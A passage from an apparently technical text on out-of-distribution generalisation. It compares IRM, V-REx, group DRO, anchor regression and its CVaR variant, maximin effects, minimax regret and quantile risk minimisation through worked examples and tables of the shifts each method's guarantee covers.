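V-REx can fail badly when noise levels differ, as the example with X₁ and X₂ shows. The risk of the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

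σ² [ (a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)² ] + b²

This risk is equal in the two training environments only if a = 0 and b = 1. With a large β, V-REx therefore predicts Y from X₂ and ignores the cause. Its risk is then 1 whatever σ² is, but can rise if the way X₂ is generated changes. The causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalises that difference although it comes only from noise. Krueger and colleagues also report that V-REx did poorly, and IRM well, in simulations where the noise in Y varied across environments. Environments can also differ yet have equal risks, since shifts of the same size in opposite directions may raise the risk equally.

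V-REx has an advantage over IRM when covariate shift accompanies a misleading feature. Krueger and colleagues made some digits, classes or shades of colour rarer in one training environment than in the other, and tried 340 combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some levels of strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of trials.

### Matching features or gradients

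Other penalties compare the model's features or gradients between environments. CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun and Saenko developed for neural networks, penalises differences in the covariances of the learned features, and common versions for domain generalisation also match the means. Fishr, by Ramé, Dancette and Cord, penalises differences in the variance of the gradients of each case's loss with respect to the final layer's weights. These gradients depend on the prediction errors, so Fishr uses the outcomes, whereas CORAL's penalty uses only the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues object to matching feature distributions because the distribution of a true cause may differ between environments. If death rates differ between two hospitals, a model whose features have the same distribution in both would wrongly predict the same average mortality for each.

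### The number of environments in the linear case

The main guarantee for IRM assumes that both the representation and the final predictor are linear. Arjovsky and colleagues consider d inputs that are linear combinations of stable and unstable features. They prove that if a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs) satisfies IRM's invariance constraint in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, it satisfies it in all valid environments. With 10 inputs, this requires more than 7 environments at rank 5 and more than 19 at rank 1. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) set out to remove the linearity assumption.

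The theorem does not establish which rank the IRM objective selects. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses the solution itself for classification. In its model, the outcome y is 1 or −1, and the features are Gaussian given y. The stable features have mean yμ_c in every environment, while the d_u unstable features have mean yμₑ, which varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and there are more than d_u training environments, every useful solution that satisfies the constraint ignores the unstable features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are d_u or fewer environments and the means μₑ are linearly independent, the best such solution relies on the unstable features.

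A combination of unstable features can look stable in a few environments. For example, suppose two unstable measurements, each with noise variance 1, average 2 and 1 among patients with a disease in hospital A, and 1 and 2 in hospital B. Among patients without the disease, the averages are −2 and −1 in hospital A, and −1 and −2 in hospital B. Each measurement predicts the disease better in one hospital than in the other, but the sum of the measurements has mean 3 with the disease, mean −3 without it, and variance 2 in both hospitals. The best logistic coefficient on the sum is therefore 2 × 3/2 = 3 in both.

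A representation containing the stable features and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint exactly and has a lower training risk than the stable features alone. In a new hospital with averages of −1 and −2, the sum's association with the outcome reverses. A third training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because no combination of the two measurements has the same mean in all three hospitals unless that mean is zero.

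With 1,000 unstable features, this result requires more than 1,000 hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the best invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough in the training environments.

### A small penalty without invariance

When the inputs are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves differently outside the training data, instead of counting environments as they do in the linear case.

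In each training environment, a ball surrounds each class average of the unstable features and is large enough to contain almost all the training cases from that class. The predictor uses only the stable features when a case falls inside one of these balls, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM does.

With 100 unstable features of variance 1, a typical case lies about 10 units from its class average. If the balls around the training averages have a radius of about 14, at most 4 in a million training cases fall outside them. The squared slopes in the IRM penalty shrink with the square of that proportion, so the penalty is almost zero. If the class averages in a new environment lie 15 units from all the training averages, a typical new case is about 18 units from each training average. This is outside all the balls, so the predictor treats nearly every new case as ERM would. If the relation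 between the unstable features and the outcome reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can approach or exceed 97%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalises only to environments close to the training ones, where ERM should do well anyway. Their theorem shows that the penalised objective cannot rule out a bad predictor that switches rules at the edge of the data. It does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, and a network biased towards simpler functions might not. Another reason the coloured-digits result is compatible with the theorem is that its test environment contains the same digits in the same two colours as the training data, only in different proportions.

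### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs. They reduced the coloured digits to two inputs, each either 1 or −1. X₁ is the class the digit suggests, which is wrong with probability 0.1 in every environment. X₂ is the class the colour suggests, which is wrong with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

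Let the prediction be a when both inputs are 1, and b when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1. By symmetry, it is −a and −b for the opposite inputs. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both environments if

0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b and
(b − a)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

Setting b = a gives the two solutions that IRM allows. One predicts 0 for everything, and the other predicts 0.8 or −0.8 from the digit alone. Setting a + b = 1.25 gives two more, including a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, whose predictions depend on the colour. Multiplying these predictions by a common factor cannot improve them in either environment, so IRMv1 accepts this solution. The full IRM constraint would reject it, because the average outcome among cases with a given prediction differs between the environments.

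The table shows half the mean squared error of each predictor.

| Environment: colour wrong with probability | ERM | IRM (digit only) | IRMv1, very large λ | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the colour-dependent solution because that solution has lower training risk, and then does worse than ERM in the test environment. Strengthening the penalty makes IRMv1 rely more on colour. The extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the wrong label less than about 15% of the time, so they were absent from the original experiment, where it did so 25% of the time.

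Kamath and colleagues repeated this with networks trained on coloured images. IRMv1 lost its advantage and did about as well as ERM. This result differs from the calculation, which is unsurprising because the networks had to learn to recognise the digits and may not have reached the exact minimum. IRMv1's failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Sampling error can also hide an invariant predictor. Three environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time have an invariant predictor. But if limited data put these rates at 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small errors in the colour rates, the only predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint exactly is the constant 0. A finite λ tolerates small violations, but its best value depends on the amount of data.

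Even the full version of IRM can select the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which has a stable relation to the outcome only when used alone. The spread of the second feature varies between environments, so it is more informative in some than in others. If it is more informative than the first in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although the first has the lower worst-case risk. The difference is small in this example, with a worst-case risk of 0.50 instead of 0.47.

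### Which shifts favour IRM over ERM

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared how many cases ERM and IRM need. Under covariate shift, the relation of the outcome to all the inputs is already invariant, so the two methods approach the same predictor. They also need similar numbers of cases, and neither has a clear advantage.

The methods differ when some input is an effect of the outcome or shares a hidden cause with it, while the other inputs keep a stable relation to the outcome. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues let the average squared slope be at most ε, and prove for linear and polynomial models that, with order 1/ε² cases, IRM comes within a distance of order √ε from the invariant predictor. Halving that distance therefore takes about 16 times as many cases.

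This result requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, or 100 for a quadratic model with ten inputs. The polynomial assumption makes a positive result possible despite the nonlinear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because a polynomial of limited degree can't follow one rule near the training data and a completely different one elsewhere.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of the coloured digits. IRM did much better than ERM on the three in which the colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. On the version with covariate shift, neither method was clearly better. This matters for ordinary image datasets, where people assign the labels by looking at the images. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the relation from image to label to be fairly stable in such data, and ERM to do well. They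 see more use for invariance where the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray.

### Remedies and what they repair

The most direct way to address the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues is to train on more varied environments, but Kamath and colleagues show that far fewer can be enough in some families of environments. If the inputs and outcomes take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the environments, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that satisfy the full IRM constraint in every environment in the family. The values of an analytic function on a small interval determine it on the whole range, so this assumption rules out a relation that holds in training and then changes abruptly.

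Adding environments does not necessarily fix IRMv1. In the two-input example, adding any number of environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time leaves the selected predictor unchanged. More environments also do not solve the general nonlinear case unless they nearly cover the possible environments, in which case ERM or group DRO could work instead.

Another remedy is to add the V-REx penalty to IRMv1. In the table, the colour-dependent solution has training risks of about 0.15 and 0.17, while the digit predictor has 0.18 in both environments. The combined penalty therefore favours the digit predictor, but only if β exceeds about 600, because the colour-dependent solution's two risks differ so little. It would penalise the digit predictor too if the digits were less reliable in one environment. It also doesn't answer the objections of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who extend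 their results to V-REx and similar objectives. In the example with hospitals A and B, the sum of the two measurements has the same distribution given the disease in both hospitals, so equalising the risks doesn't rule out a predictor that uses it.

In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proposed an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry less information. The bottleneck can remove an unstable feature that adds little to the stable ones. But limiting information does not by itself separate stable from unstable features, so it offers no general protection when the unstable ones predict better in training.

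*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces the constraint with a reciprocal one, called MRI, which requires the average prediction among cases with the same outcome to be equal across environments. MRI-v1 is a simplified version, the counterpart of IRMv1. The paper compares the two on two versions of the coloured digits, the second of which appears to have much less label noise. Test losses on the first and second versions were 0.69 and 0.47 for IRMv1 with the better of two optimisation methods, 0.64 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, and 0.58 and 0.24 for a reference model that ignores colour. The gain on the second version suggests that MRI-v1 avoids much of the problem that Kamath and colleagues found. However, Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching predictions within each outcome fails if the mix of digits changes. For example, one environment might contain more digits that are hard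 to read, which would alter the average prediction of even a perfect digit classifier.

Some recent work changes the problem instead of repairing the penalty. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the IRM idea to data without outcomes. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one prediction rule holds everywhere. Its method learns one set of features for predicting the outcome and another for describing the style of an environment, such as the habitat around a camera trap. It then fits a separate classifier for each training environment. At a new site, it compares the styles of unlabelled images with those of the training environments and averages the classifiers from the most similar environments, giving closer matches more weight.

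This method allows the relation between the stable features and the outcome to change, a case that every invariance penalty excludes. Its guarantee assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules, and one term in the error bound depends on how close the nearest training environments are to the new one. If styles vary in two dimensions, cutting that term to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many training environments. Unlike IRM and V-REx, the method also needs a set of inputs from the new environment before it can make predictions there.

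## Separating shift from noise in the worst environment

Group DRO and V-REx compare environments by their total risk. That risk can be high because the environment shifts the data in a way the model handles badly, or because its outcomes are hard for any model to predict. With squared error, the risk of a linear model with coefficients b is the squared mean residual plus the noise level:

Rₑ(b) = μₑ(b)² + σₑ²(b)

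Suppose a model has mean residual 2 and noise variance 1 in one hospital, and mean residual 0 and noise variance 5 in another, so its risk is 5 in both. In a linear model, tripling the shift triples the mean residual. A new hospital like the first but with three times the shift would therefore have a risk of 37, while tripling the shift in the second would leave its risk at 5.

Each environment's mean squared error is the sum of its squared mean residual and its noise variance. Group DRO minimises the largest of these sums and V-REx penalises their variance, so both can miss a shift if the sums happen to be equal, and both can respond to a difference in noise as if it were a shift. In anchor regression, γ multiplies only the squared mean residuals. Noise still contributes to the loss, but a noisy environment gets no extra weight for being noisy.

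### Shifts of equal size in opposite directions

The small model with a hidden confounder, X = A + H + εX and Y = X + 2H + εY, shows how a shift can go unnoticed when the two environments are A = 1 and A = −1. Without an intercept, the mean residual is (1 − b)A, and the risk is

(1 − b)² + [(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1]

where the term in square brackets is the noise level. Squaring removes the sign of A, so the two environments have the same risk at every b.

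Group DRO therefore returns the OLS coefficient, 5/3. V-REx also returns 5/3, since the variance of the risks is zero at every b, so β has no effect. For IRMv1, both environments have E[X²] = 3 and E[XY] = 5, so the slope in its penalty is −2b(5 − 3b), which is zero at b = 5/3. The OLS coefficient has the lowest risk and no penalty, so IRMv1 selects it at every λ.

But this coefficient gives mean residuals of −2/3 and 2/3, so its predictions are too high on average in one environment and too low in the other. Anchor regression with γ above 1 penalises these nonzero means.

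Allowing an intercept does not help group DRO or V-REx, but it helps IRM if the final predictor includes the intercept, because the best prediction within an environment is 2X − A. The best intercept, −A, differs between environments, so no linear predictor satisfies IRM's constraint exactly.

The problem is more general when the model includes an intercept. If two equally weighted hospitals differ only by a shift in the mean of X, the OLS intercept places their mean residuals at equal distances on either side of zero. Their risks are then equal whatever the original shifts were, so V-REx returns OLS for any such pair. Adding a third environment with A = 0 makes the risks unequal. V-REx then gives 1.40 at β = 100 and 1.11 at β = 10,000, approaching the causal coefficient of 1. Group DRO stays at 5/3 because the unshifted environment never has the highest risk.

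### A noisy environment and a rare shift

The opposite error appears in an example from Londschien, with two inputs and two hidden confounders:

X = δₑ + H + εX
Y = H₁ + H₂ + εY

Every noise term has variance 1, except that εY has variance 2 in the common type of environment. This type supplies 90% of the data, and its shift δₑ is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). In the rare type, the shift is (0, 3) or (0, −3). The common type therefore has more noise and a smaller shift than the rare type.

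Let V = (1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₂)² + b₁² + b₂², the part of the noise level that depends on the coefficients. The risks are

common type: b₁² + V + 2
rare type: 9b₂² + V + 1

Group DRO returns b = (0.344, 0.352), which has a risk of 3.21 in both types. OLS on the pooled data returns almost the same coefficients, (0.345, 0.345), with risks of 3.22 in the common type and 3.17 in the rare type, so group DRO does slightly worse on the rare type. Its solution minimises a weighted average of the risks in which the rare type has a weight of 9.3%, less than its share of the data. The extra noise in the common type raises that type's risk, so group DRO gives it weight that would otherwise have protected against the shift in the rare type.

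At β = 0, V-REx weights the four environments equally and returns (0.40, 0.15), with a risk of 3.42 in the noisy type and 2.47 in the shifted type. As β grows, it moves to the group DRO solution, which has the lowest risk of all predictors whose risk is the same in both types. The penalty raises the risk in the shifted type by 0.74 and lowers it in the noisy type by 0.21.

### CVaR anchor regression

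Ordinary anchor regression avoids chasing noise, but it averages the squared mean residuals, so a rare shift counts for little unless γ is large. Londschien replaces the average with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of the data. CVaR anchor regression minimises

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ(b)²)

where wₑ is the share of environment e. The CVaR equals the maximum of Σₑ qₑ μₑ² over weights qₑ that add up to 1, with each qₑ between 0 and wₑ/α. At α = 1 the weights must equal the shares, which gives ordinary anchor regression. At α = 0.1 an environment can count for up to ten times its share.

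In the example, α = 0.1 lets the rare type receive all the weight. With γ = 1, the objective is therefore V + 1.9 plus the larger of b₁² and 9b₂². The two terms are equal at the minimum, so b₁ = 3b₂, and setting the derivative to zero gives b = (12/29, 4/29), or about (0.41, 0.14). The table compares the methods, and its last column gives the risk in a new environment with a shift of (0, 6), twice the rare shift.

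| Method | Coefficients | Common, noisy type | Rare, shifted type | Rare shift doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 | 6.38 |
| Group DRO | (0.34, 0.35) | 3.21 | 3.21 | 6.57 |
| OLS, environments weighted equally | (0.40, 0.15) | 3.42 | 2.47 | 3.11 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | (0.18, 0.18) | 3.45 | 2.70 | 3.56 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 | 2.97 |
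| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 | 2.96 |

Group DRO minimises the highest risk in any training environment, and on that criterion it does better than CVaR anchor regression, with 3.21 against 3.45. It also does better on the worst mixture of the training environments and has a lower average training risk, 3.21 against 3.35. If new hospitals will resemble the training hospitals and the priority is to limit the largest error at any of them, group DRO is the right choice here.

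However, a small increase in the rare shift, from 3 to more than about 3.3, reverses the ranking and gives group DRO the higher worst-case risk. At twice the original shift, its risk is more than double that of CVaR anchor regression.

OLS with equally weighted environments is simpler and achieves much of this improvement. It comes close to CVaR anchor regression in every column because equal weighting raises the influence of the rare type from 10% to 50%. Equal weighting would help less if there were many common environments and only one or two rare ones, which is the case CVaR anchor regression is meant for.

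### The shifts it covers

The guarantee has the same form as the anchor regression theorem. Under the linear structural model, the objective equals the highest risk over a set of shifts v, which is now the union over all permitted weights q of the ellipsoids

vvᵀ ⪯ γ Σₑ qₑ δₑδₑᵀ

The proof applies the steps of the original theorem to each choice of weights and takes the maximum. The union contains the ellipsoid of ordinary anchor regression at the same γ and lies inside the ellipsoid at γ/α.

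If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share, the set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images (the smallest convex region that contains them all), scaled by a factor of √γ. So γ = 1 is enough to cover every training shift.

In the example, the set at γ = 1 and α = 0.1 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3). The set for ordinary anchor regression is a disc, because the mean squared shift is 0.9 in both directions. The disc reaches the rare shifts only at γ = 10, where its area is 28, against the diamond's 6. It then also covers (3, 0), which is three times the largest shift in that direction in the training data. This extra protection explains why ordinary anchor regression at γ = 10 has a higher risk than the CVaR version in all three columns.

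The diamond is also less cautious about combinations. It does not include (1, 3), where both shifts occur at once, until γ reaches 4.

The guarantee uses the average noise level, as in ordinary anchor regression, so the objective at the solution, 3.35, is lower than the risk in the noisy type, 3.45.

### When group DRO gives the same answer

If the noise has mean zero and the same covariance matrix in every environment, then σₑ²(b) does not depend on e. The maximum of μₑ² + σ² is then σ² plus the maximum of μₑ², so group DRO and CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and a small α select the same coefficients. If εY had the same variance in both types, group DRO would also return (0.41, 0.14). For larger α, CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 likewise minimises the CVaR of the environments' total risks.

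Equal noise therefore removes one of its advantages over group DRO, but a γ above 1 still extends protection beyond the training shifts. In the model with shifts of 1 and −1, the noise levels and squared mean residuals are equal across environments, so the choice of α makes no difference and only γ can move the coefficient away from 5/3.

### The cost in variance

A tail average depends mostly on a small part of the data, so its estimate is less stable. Londschien calculates the cost for a Gaussian anchor with variance 1:

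X = A + H + εX
Y = βX + H + εY

When shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, CVaR anchor regression has the same solution as ordinary anchor regression with a penalty of γc. The factor c is the average of the squared standardised shift over its largest fraction α, which is about 4.4 for Gaussian shifts at α = 0.1. Introducing α therefore brings no benefit with unlimited data, and it can make the estimate worse when data are limited.

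With γ fixed at 1, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the scaled variance of the estimated coefficient (variance times sample size) from 0.56 to 0.87. Most of that increase comes from the stronger effective penalty. If γ also falls to keep γc at 1, the scaled variance rises only to 0.57 at α = 0.1 and to 0.65 at α = 0.01.

When shifts are not elliptical, the better solution can outweigh this disadvantage. Londschien ran 500 simulations for each of three such models, including the example with the two types. With about 1,000 or more cases, the median and 90th percentile of the risk both fell as α decreased. With less data, a small α may have done harm in only one model.

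Noise can also distort the penalty in small environments, because the estimate again contains an excess of σₑ²/n. In a hospital with 20 patients and a noise level σₑ² of 4, the excess is 0.2, which is more than the true squared mean residual of 0.17 in either type of hospital in the example. The tail average may then select that hospital because it is small and noisy. Subtracting an estimate of the excess corrects this but makes the objective non-convex in b.

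In ordinary anchor regression, centring the data first is equivalent to including a constant in both the inputs and the anchors, but here the two can give different intercepts. Suppose there are no inputs, α is 0.25, and there are two environments. The outcome is 0 in the one with 75% of the data and 1 in the other. Centring gives a prediction of 0.25, while including a constant gives 0.5, halfway between the two outcomes. Londschien's software includes the constant.

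### Maximin effects

Another way to deal with noise is to keep the total risk but subtract a reference risk that reflects how difficult the environment is. *Maximin effects*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2015, use the risk of always predicting zero as the reference. The method solves

maximise over b the minimum of Eₑ[Y²] − Rₑ(b) over the training environments.

For an outcome with mean zero, the difference is the variance that the model explains. In the example with two types, Eₑ[Y²] is 4 in the common type and 3 in the rare type. Subtracting these values removes the difference in noise, and maximin effects then give the same coefficients as CVaR anchor regression, (0.41, 0.14). Maximin effects are therefore an alternative to separating the mean residual from the noise level when the extra noise is in the outcome.

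But the reference depends on more than noise. Suppose an input X has variance 1 in two hospitals, and its coefficient is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. The table gives the coefficient each criterion selects for three combinations of noise. The last column is minimax regret, which uses the best possible model in each hospital as its reference.

| Noise variance in the two hospitals | Group DRO | Maximin effects | Minimax regret |
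|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Group DRO fits whichever hospital is noisier. Maximin effects ignore the noise but always select the weaker effect. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the maximin solution is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the environments' coefficients. If the two coefficients were −1 and 2, the solution would be 0, and the model would always predict zero. Maximin is cautious in that it never does worse than predicting zero in any training environment, but it can discard an effect that is useful in most of them.

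### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract the lowest risk that any model in the chosen class could achieve in that environment. They solve

minimise over f the maximum of Rₑ(f) − min_g Rₑ(g) over e

where g ranges over the same class of models as f. The difference is the *regret*, the amount by which f falls short of the best model for e.

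One example has two distributions and two candidate estimates of a mean. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second.

| Estimate | Risk, first | Risk, second | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the more sensible estimate. Minimising the highest risk selects 0.6 because the second distribution has a variance of 0.25 that no estimate can remove.

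Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimising the highest risk works better than minimising the highest regret. Suppose model A has risks of 0.50 and 0.90 in two environments, model B has 0.51 and 0.40, and the best achievable risks are 0 and 0.40. The highest regret is 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B, so minimax regret selects A, even though A's risk is only 0.01 lower than B's in the first environment and 0.50 higher in the second. This can happen when the best models for different environments vary greatly, for example because some of them overfit.

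The answer also depends on the class of models. In the example with two types, a linear model with an intercept can reach risks of 3 and 2, which differ only because of the noise in Y. Minimax regret again returns (0.41, 0.14). Without an intercept, the best achievable risks are 3.17 and 2.41, and minimax regret returns (0.37, 0.21), with risks of 3.34 and 2.59.

### What the regret guarantee covers

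Freni and colleagues prove that the highest regret over all mixtures of the training environments equals the highest regret in any single training environment. This is because the lowest achievable risk in a mixture cannot be lower than the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks in its parts, so the regret in a mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of the regrets in its parts. Group DRO has the same property for the risk.

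If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee extends to any new environment whose average outcome, as a function of the inputs, is a weighted average of the training functions. This holds for maximin effects and regret at any noise level, though for regret the model class must contain those weighted averages. For the risk itself, it can fail if the noise level varies. In the example with coefficients 0.5 and 2, the coefficient 1.25 has regret of at most 0.56 in every hospital whose own coefficient is between 0.5 and 2.

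These criteria do not require a linear model. Freni and colleagues grow the trees of a random forest as usual, then reset the leaf values to minimise the maximum across environments of the risk, the negative explained variance or the regret. The three objectives differ only by a constant for each environment, so the same convex optimisation solves all three. In a simulation where both the inputs and their relation to the outcome changed between three environments, the squared distance from the function that minimises the highest squared error across environments averaged 2.25 for their forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a group DRO network. The network's result may partly reflect its architecture and settings.

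### Computing regret without a model for each environment

Computing minimax regret requires the best achievable risk in every environment, so Agarwal and Zhang's method fits a separate model to each. This is slow with many environments and unreliable in small ones. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid this for squared error.

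They start from the fact that regret then measures the distance between the model h and the true conditional mean of the outcome, less the smallest distance that any model in the class could reach. To estimate it, they add an adversary, a second function f that tries to predict the model's errors, and minimise over h the highest value, over environments and functions f, of

Eₑ[ 2(Y − h(X)) f(X) − f(X)² ]

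Noise in Y averages out of the first term because f depends only on X. If f can be any function, the best f is the average error at each X, and the expression then equals the mean square of that average error, which does not depend on the noise level.

The anchor penalty is the special case in which f can only be a constant c. The expression is then 2cμₑ − c², whose maximum is μₑ². Anchor regression therefore detects errors that remain when averaged over a whole environment, while a richer f also detects predictions that are too high for some patients and too low for others in the same hospital.

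In theory, this method still needs one adversary per environment. Hastings and colleagues simplify it for neural networks and report that the simplified version performs comparably to minimax regret, with much less computation when there are many groups.

Subtracting a fixed reference does not remove the risk added by noise in the inputs. If one hospital measures X with an imprecise device, the measurement error adds b²s² to its risk, where s² is the error variance. This term depends on b, so maximin effects and minimax regret can both still give that hospital extra weight. CVaR anchor regression averages the term over environments. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. An analyst who expects more hospitals with such devices would want the model to rely less on X, but the anchor guarantee doesn't cover that case.

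### Quantile risk minimisation

Quantile risk minimisation replaces the highest risk with a quantile of the risk. For a chosen probability p, Eastwood and colleagues solve

minimise t over f and t, subject to Pr(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ p

where the probability refers to a random draw of an environment. To estimate the quantile from a few training environments, they place a smooth bell curve on each training risk, average the curves and read off the p-quantile. The smoothing gives the estimated distribution a tail beyond the highest training risk, so the method can extrapolate, which group DRO cannot do.

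Like group DRO and V-REx, it works on total risks and so does not separate shift from noise. If a single Gaussian is fitted to the training risks instead, the objective is the mean risk plus a multiple of their standard deviation, and the multiple grows with p. In the example with two types, this objective gives the same coefficients as group DRO for every p above about 0.76. Equalising the risks is useful when noise levels are equal, but here it again sacrifices the rare shifted type.

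The other weakness is that the method needs many environments. With four hospitals, there is a 66% chance that none has a risk above the true 90% quantile, and it takes 22 hospitals to reduce that chance to 10%. Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on a linear model with 1,000 simulated environments and 200,000 cases in each. Training for a given quantile produced the lowest risk at that quantile, but the estimates became less accurate with fewer environments.

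The probability p also has its stated meaning only if training and new environments are independent draws from the same population. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest collecting data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals, training on those data, and then using the model in all American hospitals. The model's risk should then stay below the estimate in roughly a proportion p of them.

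## Which shifts each guarantee covers

A method's guarantee holds only for the environments in its robustness set. The table compares seven methods. For each method, the last column gives a simple shift that falls outside the set or violates an assumption.

| Method | Robustness set | Shifts covered | Assumptions | First shift that breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | The pooled training distribution | None in general; covariate shift if the model can represent the true relation | New cases come from the training population | A change in the proportions of the environments |
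| Group DRO | All mixtures of the training groups | Subpopulation shift | Each group keeps its distribution | A mean shift within a group |
| Anchor regression | An ellipsoid of shifts, reaching √γ times their typical training size | Mean shifts of inputs, outcome or confounders | Linear equations with fixed coefficients; exogenous anchor | A shift in a direction in which the anchor moved nothing |
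| DRIG | Noise with second moments up to those of the reference plus γ times the average excess over them | Mean and variance shifts | Linear equations with fixed coefficients; a reference environment with the least noise | A shift in a direction where neither mean nor variance changed |
| CVaR anchor regression | For small α, the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ | Mean shifts, including rare ones | As for anchor regression | At γ = 1, two separate training shifts at full size together |
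| IRM | All environments where the chosen features keep their relation to the outcome | Any change in the other features | Stable features without hidden confounding; enough varied environments | A change in a feature that only looked stable in training |
| V-REx | For very large β, all weighted sums of the training environments, including negative weights | Changes in the strength of a misleading feature, even beyond the training range | Equal noise levels | A change of noise level |

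A predictor may still do well outside its robustness set, as anchor regression with γ = 5 did at a shift of 4 in the small model with one input.

Covariate shift is harmless for ERM only if the model can represent the true average outcome at every value of the inputs and the new inputs lie where the training data had cases. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation is the best line only for the mix of inputs in the training data.

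Differences in noise between the training environments influence the choices of both V-REx and group DRO, but group DRO's guarantee for mixtures remains true.

Kostin and colleagues classify methods by what the training data must determine. IRM and V-REx aim to handle shifts of any size, so the data must determine the stable relation completely. Anchor regression and DRIG aim to handle only shifts of limited size, and can work even when the causal coefficients remain partly unknown, provided that new shifts are in directions seen in training.

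Anchor methods and group DRO are more alike than they appear in the table. Londschien proves that the objective of CVaR anchor regression equals the CVaR of the environments' risks in a modified copy of the training data, where every shift is √γ times as large and all environments share the average noise distribution. With γ = 4 and a small α, the method is therefore group DRO on hypothetical hospitals that differ only in the ways the real ones do, but twice as much.

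### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a hospital network records two inputs. The average of the first differs between hospitals, while the second has the same distribution at all of them. At a new hospital, the distribution of the second input is different.

The following model adds a second input to the small model used so far. The anchor A is 1 or −1, and all variables are Gaussian. In the *confounded version*, a hidden variable H₂ influences both the second input and the outcome:

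X₁ = A + H₁ + ε₁
X₂ = H₂ + ε₂
Y = X₁ + 2H₁ + H₂ + εY

In the *causal version*, X₂ has no confounder and raises Y directly:

X₁ = A + H₁ + ε₁
X₂ = ε₂
Y = X₁ + 2H₁ + ½X₂ + ε₃ + εY

In the causal version, ε₂ has variance 2 and ε₃ has variance ½. All other noise terms in both versions have variance 1. In both versions, X₂ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with Y, and the terms that differ between the two equations for Y have total variance 1. The observed variables therefore have the same joint distribution, so the versions cannot be distinguished using any amount of training data.

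Let b₂ be the coefficient a predictor gives to X₂. The two inputs are independent, so the risk splits into a part for each. If a new environment shifts X₂ by t, the second input's share of the risk is

(a − b₂)²t² + 1 − 2b₂ + 2b₂²

where a is the true causal coefficient, 0 in the confounded version and ½ in the causal one. In training t is 0, and the share is smallest at b₂ = ½. Anchor regression returns this value at every γ, because X₂ has mean zero in every environment and b₂ cannot affect the mean residuals. OLS, DRIG, group DRO and V-REx return it too, because the share is the same in every training environment.

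The table gives the share after a shift of 4.

| Coefficient on X₂ | Confounded version | Causal version | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| ¼ | 1.625 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

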